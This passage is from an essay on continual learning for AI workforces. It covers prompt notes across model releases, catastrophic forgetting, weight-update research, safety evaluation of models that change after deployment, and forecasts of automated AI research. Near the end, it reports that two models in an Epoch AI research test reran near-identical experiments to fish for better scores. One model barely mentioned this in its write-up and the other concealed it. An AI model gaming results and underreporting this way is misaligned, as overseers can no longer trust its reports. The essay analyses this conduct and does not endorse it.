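No public evidence shows how much deployment experience contributed to the improvement in Anthropic's releases, as opposed to better methods, other data and more compute. All four grew together, much as capital and experience did at Calship, so a smooth curve of AECI scores against completed tasks would not show that Anthropic had trained on any of those tasks. A developer could measure the effect by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes deployment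 records, but no such comparison is public for a Claude model. The best guess is that deployment experience accounts for a small part of each release's improvement, given how much of it Anthropic has promised not to train on and how easily developers can produce other training exercises.

Deployment experience has improved the instructions given to the models. Anthropic's engineers read transcripts of their colleagues' work with Claude Code and noticed that standing instructions, skills and user requests often contradicted each other. A single request might tell the model both to add suitable documentation and to add no comments. The engineers rewrote the instructions, which required no training.

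### Notes written for the previous model

Users often write instructions to correct a model's habits. If a model tends to stop before checking its work, a user adds a line telling it to check. When the next model checks without prompting, the same line makes it check too much.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to remove instructions such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task" because they cause the model to over-verify. According to the guide, removing them saves tokens with no loss in quality. It gives the same advice about older software that adds a separate checking step. A team that had learned from experience to require a second check, and had written this into its instructions, was now using extra tokens without getting better results.

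Other old instructions could make results worse as well as waste money. A code-review prompt that says "be conservative" may lead Opus 5 to leave out real bugs, because it can take the words literally. A prompt that asks the model to write out its full reasoning may now make it refuse. The guide also recommends retesting workarounds for reading images and settings for how much the model thinks. But these are exceptions, since Anthropic found that Opus 5 works well with most prompts written for Opus 4.8.

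In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, without a measurable drop in scores on its coding evaluations. Including examples of how to use a tool had been standard advice, but these examples discouraged the newer models from trying other approaches.

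The result is good evidence that most of those instructions no longer helped with ordinary coding. It is weaker evidence about the strictest ones, which Anthropic had added to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files, because an evaluation can easily miss the situations where those disasters would happen. A company with a similar rule should test the new model on the dangerous case before deleting the rule.

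Shihipar recommends devoting most of a project's notes to the "gotchas" of its codebase, such as an unusual place where the team keeps certain definitions. Even a better model could not infer these, so notes about the work should remain useful after a new model is released, while notes about the old model's weaknesses may become outdated.

It can be hard to tell whether a note makes up for an old model's weakness or describes the task itself. Suppose a file says "run the tests twice". Someone may have written this because the old model misread test results, or because the tests fail at random. The new model can ignore the note in the first case but needs it in the second. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests assuming that any technique that names a model was measured on that model, and testing it before using it on another. A team's notes should therefore also record which model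 made the mistake.

At the Opus line's average release pace, a team would have to repeat this review about six times a year to stay current. The simplest method is to run some typical tasks with and without each group of instructions. This takes little effort for a coding team with good tests, but it is much harder in research, where a bad instruction may only make the agents pursue slightly worse ideas.

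### Replacing the whole workforce

A new model release resembles a human organization replacing all its workers on the same day. The replacements are usually better trained than their predecessors, an advantage that shipyards could not count on when they replaced welders. But none of the replacements has worked there before. In the ambulance companies that David and Brachet studied, by contrast, most of the staff stayed from one quarter to the next, and a newcomer could ride with a veteran.

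How much an organization loses by switching to a new model depends on how it used the old one. A stateless workforce has no local experience to lose, so a better model is almost pure gain. A workforce with months of notes and scripts has more to lose. Scripts will usually keep working, and facts about the codebase will stay true until someone changes the code, but advice on getting good work out of the model needs retesting. The new instances may also interpret old notes differently from the instances that wrote them.

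After a new model is released, customers can usually run it alongside the old one for a while and compare them on the same tasks. An instance of the old model can also help explain files that the new one finds confusing. It will not remember writing them, but it starts from the same weights as the instance that did. The old model eventually becomes unavailable. Anthropic, for instance, removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from its Claude app and Claude Code in January 2026, so anyone who wanted their help there with a handover had to ask before then.

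## Continual learning by changing the weights during use

Retraining may take months to turn a lesson into better work. With weight-based continual learning, a developer could instead update the weights every evening on that day's work. A repair that took three attempts on Monday might then take one on Tuesday, with no note to write or find. The main obstacle, which researchers have known about for more than 35 years, is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier.

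### Why daily training goes wrong

Suppose a model estimates how many hours a software repair will take. It adds one weight if the repair involves the database and another if it involves payroll. The weights are 3 and 1, so the model correctly predicts four hours for a repair to the payroll part of the database. One day, all the repairs are to other parts of the database, and each takes two hours. Training on these repairs lowers the database weight from 3 to 2 but doesn't change the payroll weight, because none of them involved payroll. The model now correctly predicts two hours for the other parts, but it predicts three hours for the payroll part, which still takes four.

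This is catastrophic forgetting on a very small scale. Weights of 2 and 2 fit all the repairs, so the model could have held both lessons, and training would have found those weights if the day's examples had included some old payroll cases. For this reason, developers often mix old material with new, a method called replay. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model with more experience has more to replay. A modern model has been through several rounds of training, and each left something worth preserving.

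Lin and colleagues taught a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Full fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights, cut its score by 89%. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, cut it by 71%. Each training batch consisted of 64 paraphrases of a single fact. Training on such narrow material does nothing to preserve the model's other knowledge, and a day's work on one project could be nearly as narrow.

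A network can also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and others published the best-known study of it in *Nature* (announced by the Canadian AI institute Amii, 2024). The longer a deep network trains on a sequence of tasks, the worse it gets at learning new ones, according to the blog post *The Plasticity Crisis in Continual Deep Learning*.

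In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) found a severe case of a language model losing its ability to learn a new task. They trained the model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then on checking claims that depend on several facts. Accuracy on the second task fell to about zero within 40 training steps and stayed there for the remaining 360. A model without the mathematics training learned the same task normally. The loss was less severe when the first task was physics, with the model reaching 19.9% on the second task.

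Feedback from real work is also unreliable. A customer may accept bad code or reject good code, and a model trained daily would learn from both decisions. Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested a similar problem. They trained a model on companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, to predict whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report is weak evidence of how the share price will move, so bad reasoning often leads to the right answer. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question, made the model less accurate on both past and future years.

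The same experiment showed how easily a method can overfit to recent cases. ACE, the playbook method described earlier, did better on past years but failed to predict later ones. ACE changes only text, so overfitting can happen without weight updates. Overfitted weights are harder to correct than a playbook, because a person can read the playbook and delete a bad rule.

### Changing only a few weights

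Lin and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by changing only the weights needed to learn a new fact. They replaced part of one middle layer of the model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model looks up only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token.

To teach the model a fact, the software first counts which slots the model uses while reading paraphrases of it. It then compares these counts with the slots the model uses for 1,000 batches of ordinary text:

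score = (slot's share of lookups for the new fact) × log((1,000 + 1) / (ordinary batches that use the slot + 1))

A slot that all 1,000 ordinary batches use scores zero, however often the new fact uses it, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The second term is about 6.9 for a slot that none of them use. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots and keeps the rest of the model fixed.

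With this method, the score on general questions fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other two. When Lin and colleagues instead trained every slot that a new fact used, the model again forgot a lot, probably because some of those slots also help with grammar and other general tasks. Part of the improvement came from a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), but the model still forgot less with this method than with the others when all three used the same optimizer.

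The model in this study had memory slots from the start of training. Existing models don't, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to a model that has already finished its main training. It reports fast learning with little forgetting, although the balance between the two depended on the task. In both studies, the models learned facts, which a company can already store in a searchable file. Lin and colleagues hope sparse updates will eventually help agents get better at coding, where it is less obvious what to look up.

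### Models that prepare their own lessons

Training on a raw record of the day's work may teach very little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) showed this with short passages from a reading test in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of the passage's implications. LoRA training on this list updates the weights, and the model then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to the best answers, so the model learns to write better training material.

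| Training material | After one passage | After 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own untrained notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

*Questions answered correctly without the passage, from Zweiger and colleagues.*

Zweiger and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on its own notes about a passage. These notes eventually worked slightly better than notes written by the much stronger GPT-4.1, while training on the passage alone raised the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when they updated the model on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

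SEAL also takes a lot of compute to train. Testing one self-edit means fine-tuning and evaluating a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which are rarely available in ordinary work.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses in-context learning to produce the training signal. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's worked answer, while the student is given only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training makes its choice of each word more like the teacher's. On a test of choosing software tools, the model solved 42% of the problems without an expert example and 100% with one, so the student had a lot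 to learn from the teacher.

Because the student trains on answers it already tends to write, this method changes it less than imitating the expert directly does. A model with seven billion weights learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' answers made it lose each skill once training moved to the next.

The method also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after training on the articles themselves. A model that could read the right article for each question scored 91%. So for facts, changing the weights took a lot of computation and did no better than giving the model the right article.

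Self-distillation has a stronger case for skills, and it may suit larger models better. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with three billion weights, but four points better in one with seven billion and seven points better in one with 14 billion. It used about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. Some forgetting remained, and all the training used expert demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues left learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work, but these would make up most of an AI workforce's experience.

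### Training on one problem at a time

In test-time training, a model learns from the problem it is working on. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) explains that each input defines its own learning problem, so the model needs to do well only on that input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) applies this to long documents. The model keeps training on the text as it reads, compressing it into the weights. With 128,000 tokens of text, it ran 2.7 times faster than a model that compares each token with all the earlier ones.

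This approach suits research problems. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026) applies reinforcement learning to one open problem at a time, using a program to score each attempted solution. It reports new best results on almost every problem tried, using only an open model. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the cost by training only a small model, which generates strategies for a much larger model that writes the solutions.

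Forgetting matters little here because the updated model has only one job. For the same reason, we can infer little from these results about whether the next project would go faster. Harrington and colleagues included a kind of test-time training that resets the weights after every input, and it carried almost nothing from one task to the next. Test-time training is therefore more like thinking hard about one problem than gaining experience over many.

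### Fast and slow learning

A model might avoid some of these problems by learning at several speeds. In an ordinary language model, the part that handles context responds to every new token, while the weights stay fixed after training. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) added parts that update at speeds in between. The parts that update more often adapt faster but forget sooner.

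The resulting design, Hope, has a multi-speed memory that was added to existing models with up to eight billion weights. On three tests in which new categories of text kept arriving, models with this memory were more accurate than those using in-context learning or two other continual-learning methods. Hope was worse at recalling exact details. A version without ordinary attention, the mechanism that looks back at earlier text, found a long identification code hidden in 16,000 tokens 24.8% of the time, compared with 40.8% for a standard model. A version that kept attention scored 42.4%. An agent that needs the exact name of a database column should probably keep it in text.

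Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said in *Teaching AI to learn* on the AI news site Transformer that Nested Learning was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He also objected that people still have to prepare the training data, whereas a human learner gathers experience and works out what problem to solve.

Tiwari and colleagues presented a method at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, that updates both a model's written instructions and its weights. In each cycle, a second language model reads the full records of recent attempts, including the errors, and rewrites the first model's instructions. The software keeps several versions of the instructions that work well on different problems. Reinforcement learning then updates the first model's weights six times with those instructions in context. The instructions can hold details of the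 current task, so the weights don't have to change as much.

The combined method reached the same accuracy as reinforcement learning alone in a third as many training steps on two tasks, and in about 70% as many on mathematics. At equal accuracy, the model's behavior had drifted up to 70% less from the original. In a test that switched tasks every 200 steps, the combined method gained 21.3 points on the second task, compared with 2.6 for reinforcement learning alone. After training on mathematics, the model trained with the combined method could still learn to check claims about as well as the original model could.

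| Method | Largest model tested | What it learned | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 | Facts | No test on skills |
| Self-edits (SEAL) | 7 | Facts and a few puzzles | Earlier lessons fade |
| Self-distillation | 14 | Facts and skills | Needs expert examples |
| Nested Learning | 8 | Categories of text | Weak exact recall without attention |
| Fast and slow training | 32 | Reasoning tasks | Needs a score for each attempt |

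*Model sizes in billions of weights.*

These models are tiny compared with leading commercial ones. Transformer gives an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It is hard to predict how the methods would work at that size, because self-distillation improved with scale, but Transformer reports some evidence that larger models forget more.

### When are weight changes necessary?

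Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on the same eight-billion-weight model. Two rewrote instructions and left the weights unchanged. The others included ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation, reinforcement learning and ways of compressing context. The best method depended on how the work changed.

The model moved from choosing software tools to answering financial questions and then to biology. A method that rewrites instructions improved its financial answers by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

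The results were different when old facts became wrong. Harrington and colleagues used monthly copies of Wikipedia to teach the model 500 changed facts at each stage, then checked whether it still knew facts that had not changed. Rewriting instructions taught the changes best but damaged some unchanged knowledge. Self-distillation was worse, as its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning, which had failed on the noisy share prices, was the best weight-based method here.

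The poor result for self-distillation seems to conflict with the 89% that Shenfeld and colleagues reported on new disasters. One likely reason is that Harrington and colleagues used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which may have pulled the student back toward old answers. Another is that learning about a new earthquake doesn't require the model to replace an old answer.

In the most realistic test, agents carried out chains of tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A text playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the eight-billion-weight model's success rate from zero to 40.0%. But the smaller model learned from a stronger agent's successful runs, so its improvement came mostly from that agent's experience.

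Harrington and colleagues conclude that changing the instructions is not enough in most settings and that a model's weights often need to change. Their evidence supports this for small models with a single prompt or playbook that later tasks can overwrite. A company can avoid much of the forgetting this causes by keeping separate files for finance and biology. Larger models are also better at using notes, as the board game results showed. The study better supports its narrower claim that no single way of updating suits every kind of change.

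Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think a model should never stop learning, and they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and that the rest of the field is strange. Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating the approximation as circumstances change. Sutton's proposed design, summarized in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, gives every weight its own learning rate and adjusts those rates through experience.

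The hypothesis is a good argument against expecting one round of training to prepare a model for every workplace, but it does not show that the updates have to go into the weights. An agent with files and a search tool can also revise its picture of the world, and its files can hold much more than its weights. The case for changing the weights is strongest for skills that are hard to write down, such as noticing early that an experiment is going badly.

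Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of the network. The *Nature* study is good evidence that these resets preserve the network's ability to learn. Remembering old skills is a separate problem, though, and none of the language-model methods above has fully solved it.

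Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, take a position between the two. They want agents to store new experience in a separate memory immediately, and to move the most useful parts into the weights only occasionally. They argue that frequent weight updates cause forgetting, unstable training and loss of plasticity. Given the results so far, this is the most sensible plan for an AI workforce. It is also fairly close to what companies already do with notes and scheduled releases, except that the lessons in the notes would reliably reach the next set of weights.

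### What developers have deployed

In January 2026, no frontier developer was known to update a model's weights continuously from its work for a user or team. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stated that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. Transformer reported in January that developers froze these models' weights at deployment.

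The nearest commercial equivalent was custom fine-tuning. Google, for example, let Vertex AI customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA. A customer prepared a set of examples, and training produced an adapted version whose weights then stayed fixed. A team could repeat this every month as a slow form of continual learning, but the model would not learn from the team's work between training runs.

These reports are eleven months old, and most of the methods described above had only just appeared at the time or came later. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Published experiments from later in the year show progress, but on models far smaller than the ones Anthropic sells.

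### Many copies, many sets of weights

If a thousand copies in an AI workforce each learned from their own work, they would become a thousand different models. Their mistakes would be less alike, so agreement between them would be better evidence than it is now. But a lesson one copy learned would no longer be available to the others, and combining the changes to their weights is difficult.

The small repair model shows why. It started with a database weight of 3 and a payroll weight of 1, and the right value for both was 2. Suppose one copy learns only from database repairs and ends with weights of 2 and 1, while another learns only from payroll repairs and ends with 3 and 2. Averaging them gives 2.5 and 1.5, so the merged model has only half of each change. Adding both changes to the original weights gives the right values.

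But if both copies learned from database repairs and each lowered the database weight by 1, adding the changes would lower it by 2, which is too much, while averaging would correctly lower it by 1. With a thousand copies, averaging would shrink a change that only one copy made to a thousandth of its size, and adding would make a change they all made a thousand times too large. In a large model, the lessons overlap in ways that are hard to see, so no simple rule works for all of them.

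Sparse updates might help, because copies that learn different facts would mostly change different slots. If each fact changed 500 random slots out of a million, two copies that had each learned one fact would probably share no changed slots. After a thousand facts each, though, about 40% of the slots changed in one copy would also have changed in the other. Lin and colleagues trained only one model at a time, so their results don't show how much damage such overlaps would do.

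The safest alternative is to collect the records from all the copies and train one shared model on them. This avoids merging weights, but it brings back the cost, delay and privacy problems of retraining. A company could also give each team its own LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared model. An adapter takes much less storage than a full copy of the model, which would need about a terabyte for a trillion weights at one byte each. Each team would keep its own lessons, but other teams would not benefit from them.

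### Testing a model that keeps changing

Safety evaluations rely on the tested model being the one people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing. After release, some users object to its refusals, many of them security professionals with good reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody attacked it. Six months later, the original test result no longer describes the model in use.

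Forgetting adds to the risk, because the weights that hold a model's skills also hold its safety training. Freezing the original weights is not enough to protect that training. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, LoRA left the original weights unchanged, but the model still lost 71% of its score on general questions. A developer can restore the original behavior by removing the adapter, but the team loses everything the model learned through it.

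Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behavior either. An agent with a memory folder can pick up bad habits from its notes, so evaluators should already be testing agents with realistic memories. Notes are easier to correct than weights, though, because a person can read them and delete one bad entry, while no reliable method exists for removing one bad lesson from the weights and leaving the rest.

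The simplest reply is to test the model again after every update. A developer can copy the updated weights, test the copy and release the update only if it passes. The copy does not learn from the test, which also answers the worry that a continually learning model would learn to pass its evaluations. But a company that updated separate versions for 1,000 teams every week would need 52,000 rounds of testing a year. That might be feasible with automated tests, but not with evaluations that depend on human experts.

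The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift before it needs a full new evaluation. Developers can already measure drift by comparing how the old and new versions would answer the same prompts, and they can reduce it without giving up learning by using the fast and slow method. But an average over ordinary prompts can miss a rare, serious change. If a model starts helping with one kind of dangerous request that makes up a hundred-thousandth of its work, the average hardly moves, so the limit would need separate checks on dangerous requests.

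The initiative also proposes logging what a model has learned and separating the stable parts that hold safety behavior from the parts that may change. It aims to let researchers eventually check inside the model whether the mechanisms behind its refusals have survived an update, which could be faster than testing thousands of prompts. Until those tools are ready, a developer that wants weight-based learning would be safest to update one shared model in batches and test each batch before release. The workforce could then learn only as fast as the developer can test.

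## A worked comparison of human teams and AI instances

An AI workforce that learns slowly can still outperform a human team if it starts far enough ahead. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how large that lead must be, though it leaves out differences in quality.

Suppose a human team and an AI workforce both do a long series of similar research projects. Productivity means projects per hour of work, and the team's productivity on its first project counts as 1. The team follows an 80% learning curve:

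team's productivity on project n = n^0.32

The AI workforce starts every project afresh, so its productivity stays at a fixed number, a. The team draws level when n^0.32 equals a:

n = a^(1/0.32)

If a is 3, the team catches up after about 30 projects, which takes two and a half years at one project a month. If a is 10, it needs about 1,300 projects, which takes more than a century at the same rate. If a is below 1, the team leads from the start and its lead keeps growing.

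### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change to the model | Projects to draw level, a = 3 | Projects to draw level, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,300 |
| The team follows a 90% curve | 1,400 | 3.8 million |
| Memory makes the AI workforce 25% more productive, once | 61 | 2,600 |
| Memory puts the AI workforce on a 95% curve | 84 | 11,000 |
| The team retains 96% of its knowledge stock each month | Never | Never |
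| The problem changes every 20 projects, and the team keeps a quarter of its stock | Never | Never |
| A new model every two months is 1% more productive | Never | Never |

*The team finishes one project a month in every row.*

The second row matters because 90% was the best estimate of what experience alone contributed in the wartime factories. At that rate, a team that starts at a third of the AI workforce's productivity would need more than a century to match it.

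The 96% retention rate is Benkard's estimate for Lockheed. At one project a month, the team's knowledge stock levels off at 25 projects' worth and its productivity at 2.8. A factory with the same retention rate that finished ten units a month would reach a productivity plateau of 5.9, and would overtake an AI workforce with a = 3 after about 32 units. Forgetting therefore limits productivity most in slow work such as research, where a team gains little new experience to replace what it forgets.

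When the problem changes every 20 projects, the team peaks at 2.9 just before each change. If it kept 70% of its stock through each change, it would eventually stay above 3. The result can therefore depend on how much the new problem resembles the old one.

Memory has a smaller effect. A single 25% improvement doubles the number of projects the team needs to catch up, and a 95% curve for the AI workforce roughly triples it when a is 3. The gains measured for memory systems don't translate directly into productivity, so both rows are guesses at what a "modest" gain would be. If memory put the AI workforce on the same curve as the team, the team would never catch up.

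Retraining matters most. When a is 3, an improvement of only 1% per release keeps the AI workforce ahead permanently, because the team's gains keep shrinking. The team comes closest around its 65th project, when it is still about 7% behind. Real releases have improved well-specified work by much more than 1%.

Retraining is just as important when the AI workforce starts behind. If a is 0.5, the AI workforce overtakes the team in month 40 with a 10% improvement every two months, but takes about 45 years with a 1% improvement. So the comparison depends mainly on how good the model is at a given kind of work on the first day and how much each release improves it at that work.

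### Copies and speed

A hundred copies with a = 3 produce as much per hour as 300 human teams on their first project. One human team on an 80% curve would have to complete about 50 million projects before it worked that fast. For work that divides into independent pieces, such as fixing a thousand unrelated bugs, the number of copies therefore determines which side produces more.

Neither speed nor the number of copies changes the learning rate, so hours per project stay the same, and so does the time for a chain of projects that each depend on the one before. If the copies did learn and shared everything they learned, having more of them would get the workforce through the early doublings in completed projects sooner. On a 95% curve, their first 300 projects would cut the hours per project by about a third, but the next 300 by only another 5%.

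### Patel's case for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has done much to popularize the view that missing on-the-job learning limits what AI is good for. Transformer reports that he called it a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes his argument that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. He argues that an AI tool that is mediocre on its first day stays mediocre, however much its user adjusts the instructions.

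Patel doubts that notes can replace practice. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student try the instrument once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another beginner. The last student would still play badly, even with excellent notes.

His broader argument is that some work is hard to rehearse. A coding model can attempt the same repair a thousand times in identical copies of a program, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case to see which decision won it. Even ordering from an online shop is hard to practice because the shop will block a thousand agents trying the same checkout, though it's easy to check whether an order went through. Patel thinks this partly explains why models learned to use computers more slowly than they learned to code.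 For work like this, the useful data comes from real jobs, and developers mostly discard it.

The saxophone comparison is unfair to models in one respect, because a trained model is not a beginner at most office work. Epoch AI's board game also shows that notes can convey some skill, though the rules and tactics of a board game are fairly easy to write down. The argument about rehearsal is harder to answer. It weakens the most important row in the table above, because a new release may improve very little on work that the developer had no way to practice.

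Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, offers a different explanation for AI's limited usefulness. He observes that AI has changed law, architecture and sales far less than programming and mathematics, and attributes this to the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a training simulation and the real situation. A robot can learn to walk in simulation and then walk in reality, but many other skills transfer badly. On this account, the problem arises in training, before the model is deployed. Learning on the job would be one way to close the gap, and more realistic training would be another.

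### Can notes and new releases do the job?

Patel also gives the opposing argument. Employers often say new employees take six months to become worth their salary. If a model could keep those six months of experience in its context window, it would not need to change its weights.

A rough calculation shows how far away that is with full histories. At ten tasks a day and half a million tokens per task, an instance would accumulate about 600 million tokens in six months of working days. Patel notes that Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, so a single instance would need about 200 terabytes. Newer designs need much less per token, but the model would also have to find the right detail among hundreds of millions of tokens.

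*Prosaic Continual Learning* therefore relies on short notes and frequent releases. A new model inherits its predecessor's notes and starts by rewriting them more compactly, which frees space for more. People have to store lessons in long-term memory because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, but a model with a huge context window has less need to. The essay says that notes can give a model the right information, but greater intelligence has to wait for the next release. It also raises a practical objection to updating weights for each customer, who might have to repeat the training whenever a new model comes out.

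One reader of the essay suggested publishing notes and documentation on the open web so that later models would learn them in training. That could work well for an open-source project, but a bank could not do it.

The essay's plan suits a job where local knowledge is mostly facts and procedures. It is less convincing for skills that are hard to put into words, which retraining may also miss.

### Is weight-based learning close?

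Some companies already update their models' weights using data from users. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Tab model on records of which suggested edits users accept, drawn from more than 400 million requests a day. The data is plentiful because all those users teach the model the same skill. Learning how one company works is much harder, because a single team produces far too little data for ordinary training.

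The researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill discussed this in September 2026 in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill described a faster cycle for Composer, another Cursor model, in which the company tests the model on an internal benchmark every five hours and releases the new version only if it has improved.

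O'Neill said that small updates for one company or task lead to catastrophic forgetting after a few hundred rounds. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more but adds little new knowledge. Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so developers have to start again with a new one. All three still expected the release cycle to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point retraining and continual learning would be hard to tell apart.

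To get more from scarce data, Patel proposes self-distillation, in which the original model learns to respond as the experienced instance would. He imagines an AI system that works alongside a user for a week and, if the user approves, passes what it learned into the weights. He also proposes "dreaming", a more speculative idea in which a model builds practice environments that resemble the job it has just seen and trains in them. EfficientZero, an earlier game-playing system, did something similar with Atari games, which are much easier to simulate accurately than a law firm. After two hours of real play on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice, because it played dozens of simulated games for each real step.

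These proposals could work, but none of the evidence for them shows a large model learning one team's job over several months while keeping its other skills.

### Why Patel changed his forecast

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* calls it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build general intelligence. But by November 2026, he expected superintelligence by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where models now excel. Developers care whether a new method trains better models, and they can measure that without understanding why it works.

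In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that the missing learning abilities make models less productive and that models are worse than humans at almost everything. But he now thinks AI research may be an exception, and that progress there could supply the missing abilities. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes the same argument in more detail. Automated researchers would first find an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, and AI systems could then take only months to collect the messy real-world data they needed.

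Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a measure before an AI system can improve on it, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a new video game. The video game test measures learning directly, which helps his case. But Lee's argument would suggest that scoring well in new video games falls short of learning a job.

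Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave Patel an even shorter timeline that month, putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. His main short-term worry, quoted by Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), is that automation will rapidly increase "the quality and quantity of labor" in AI research. In the model above, quality raises a and quantity raises the number of copies, so neither requires an instance to learn from its work. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano also argued that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still be too capable for humans to compete with or control. If he is right, an AI's lack of workplace experience gives people little protection.

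### Two tests on open research questions

Patel's new forecast and the case for notes both depend on agents being able to do research that is good enough to build on. Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents can do this on whole projects.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

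Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing time and web access. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' two papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

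The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the human authors' ideas. They then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

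The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to work on, and no human newcomer tried the task under the same limit. A new graduate student might well have failed too. The scores are so low that bias alone probably doesn't explain them, but two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

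### Missing experience or something else?

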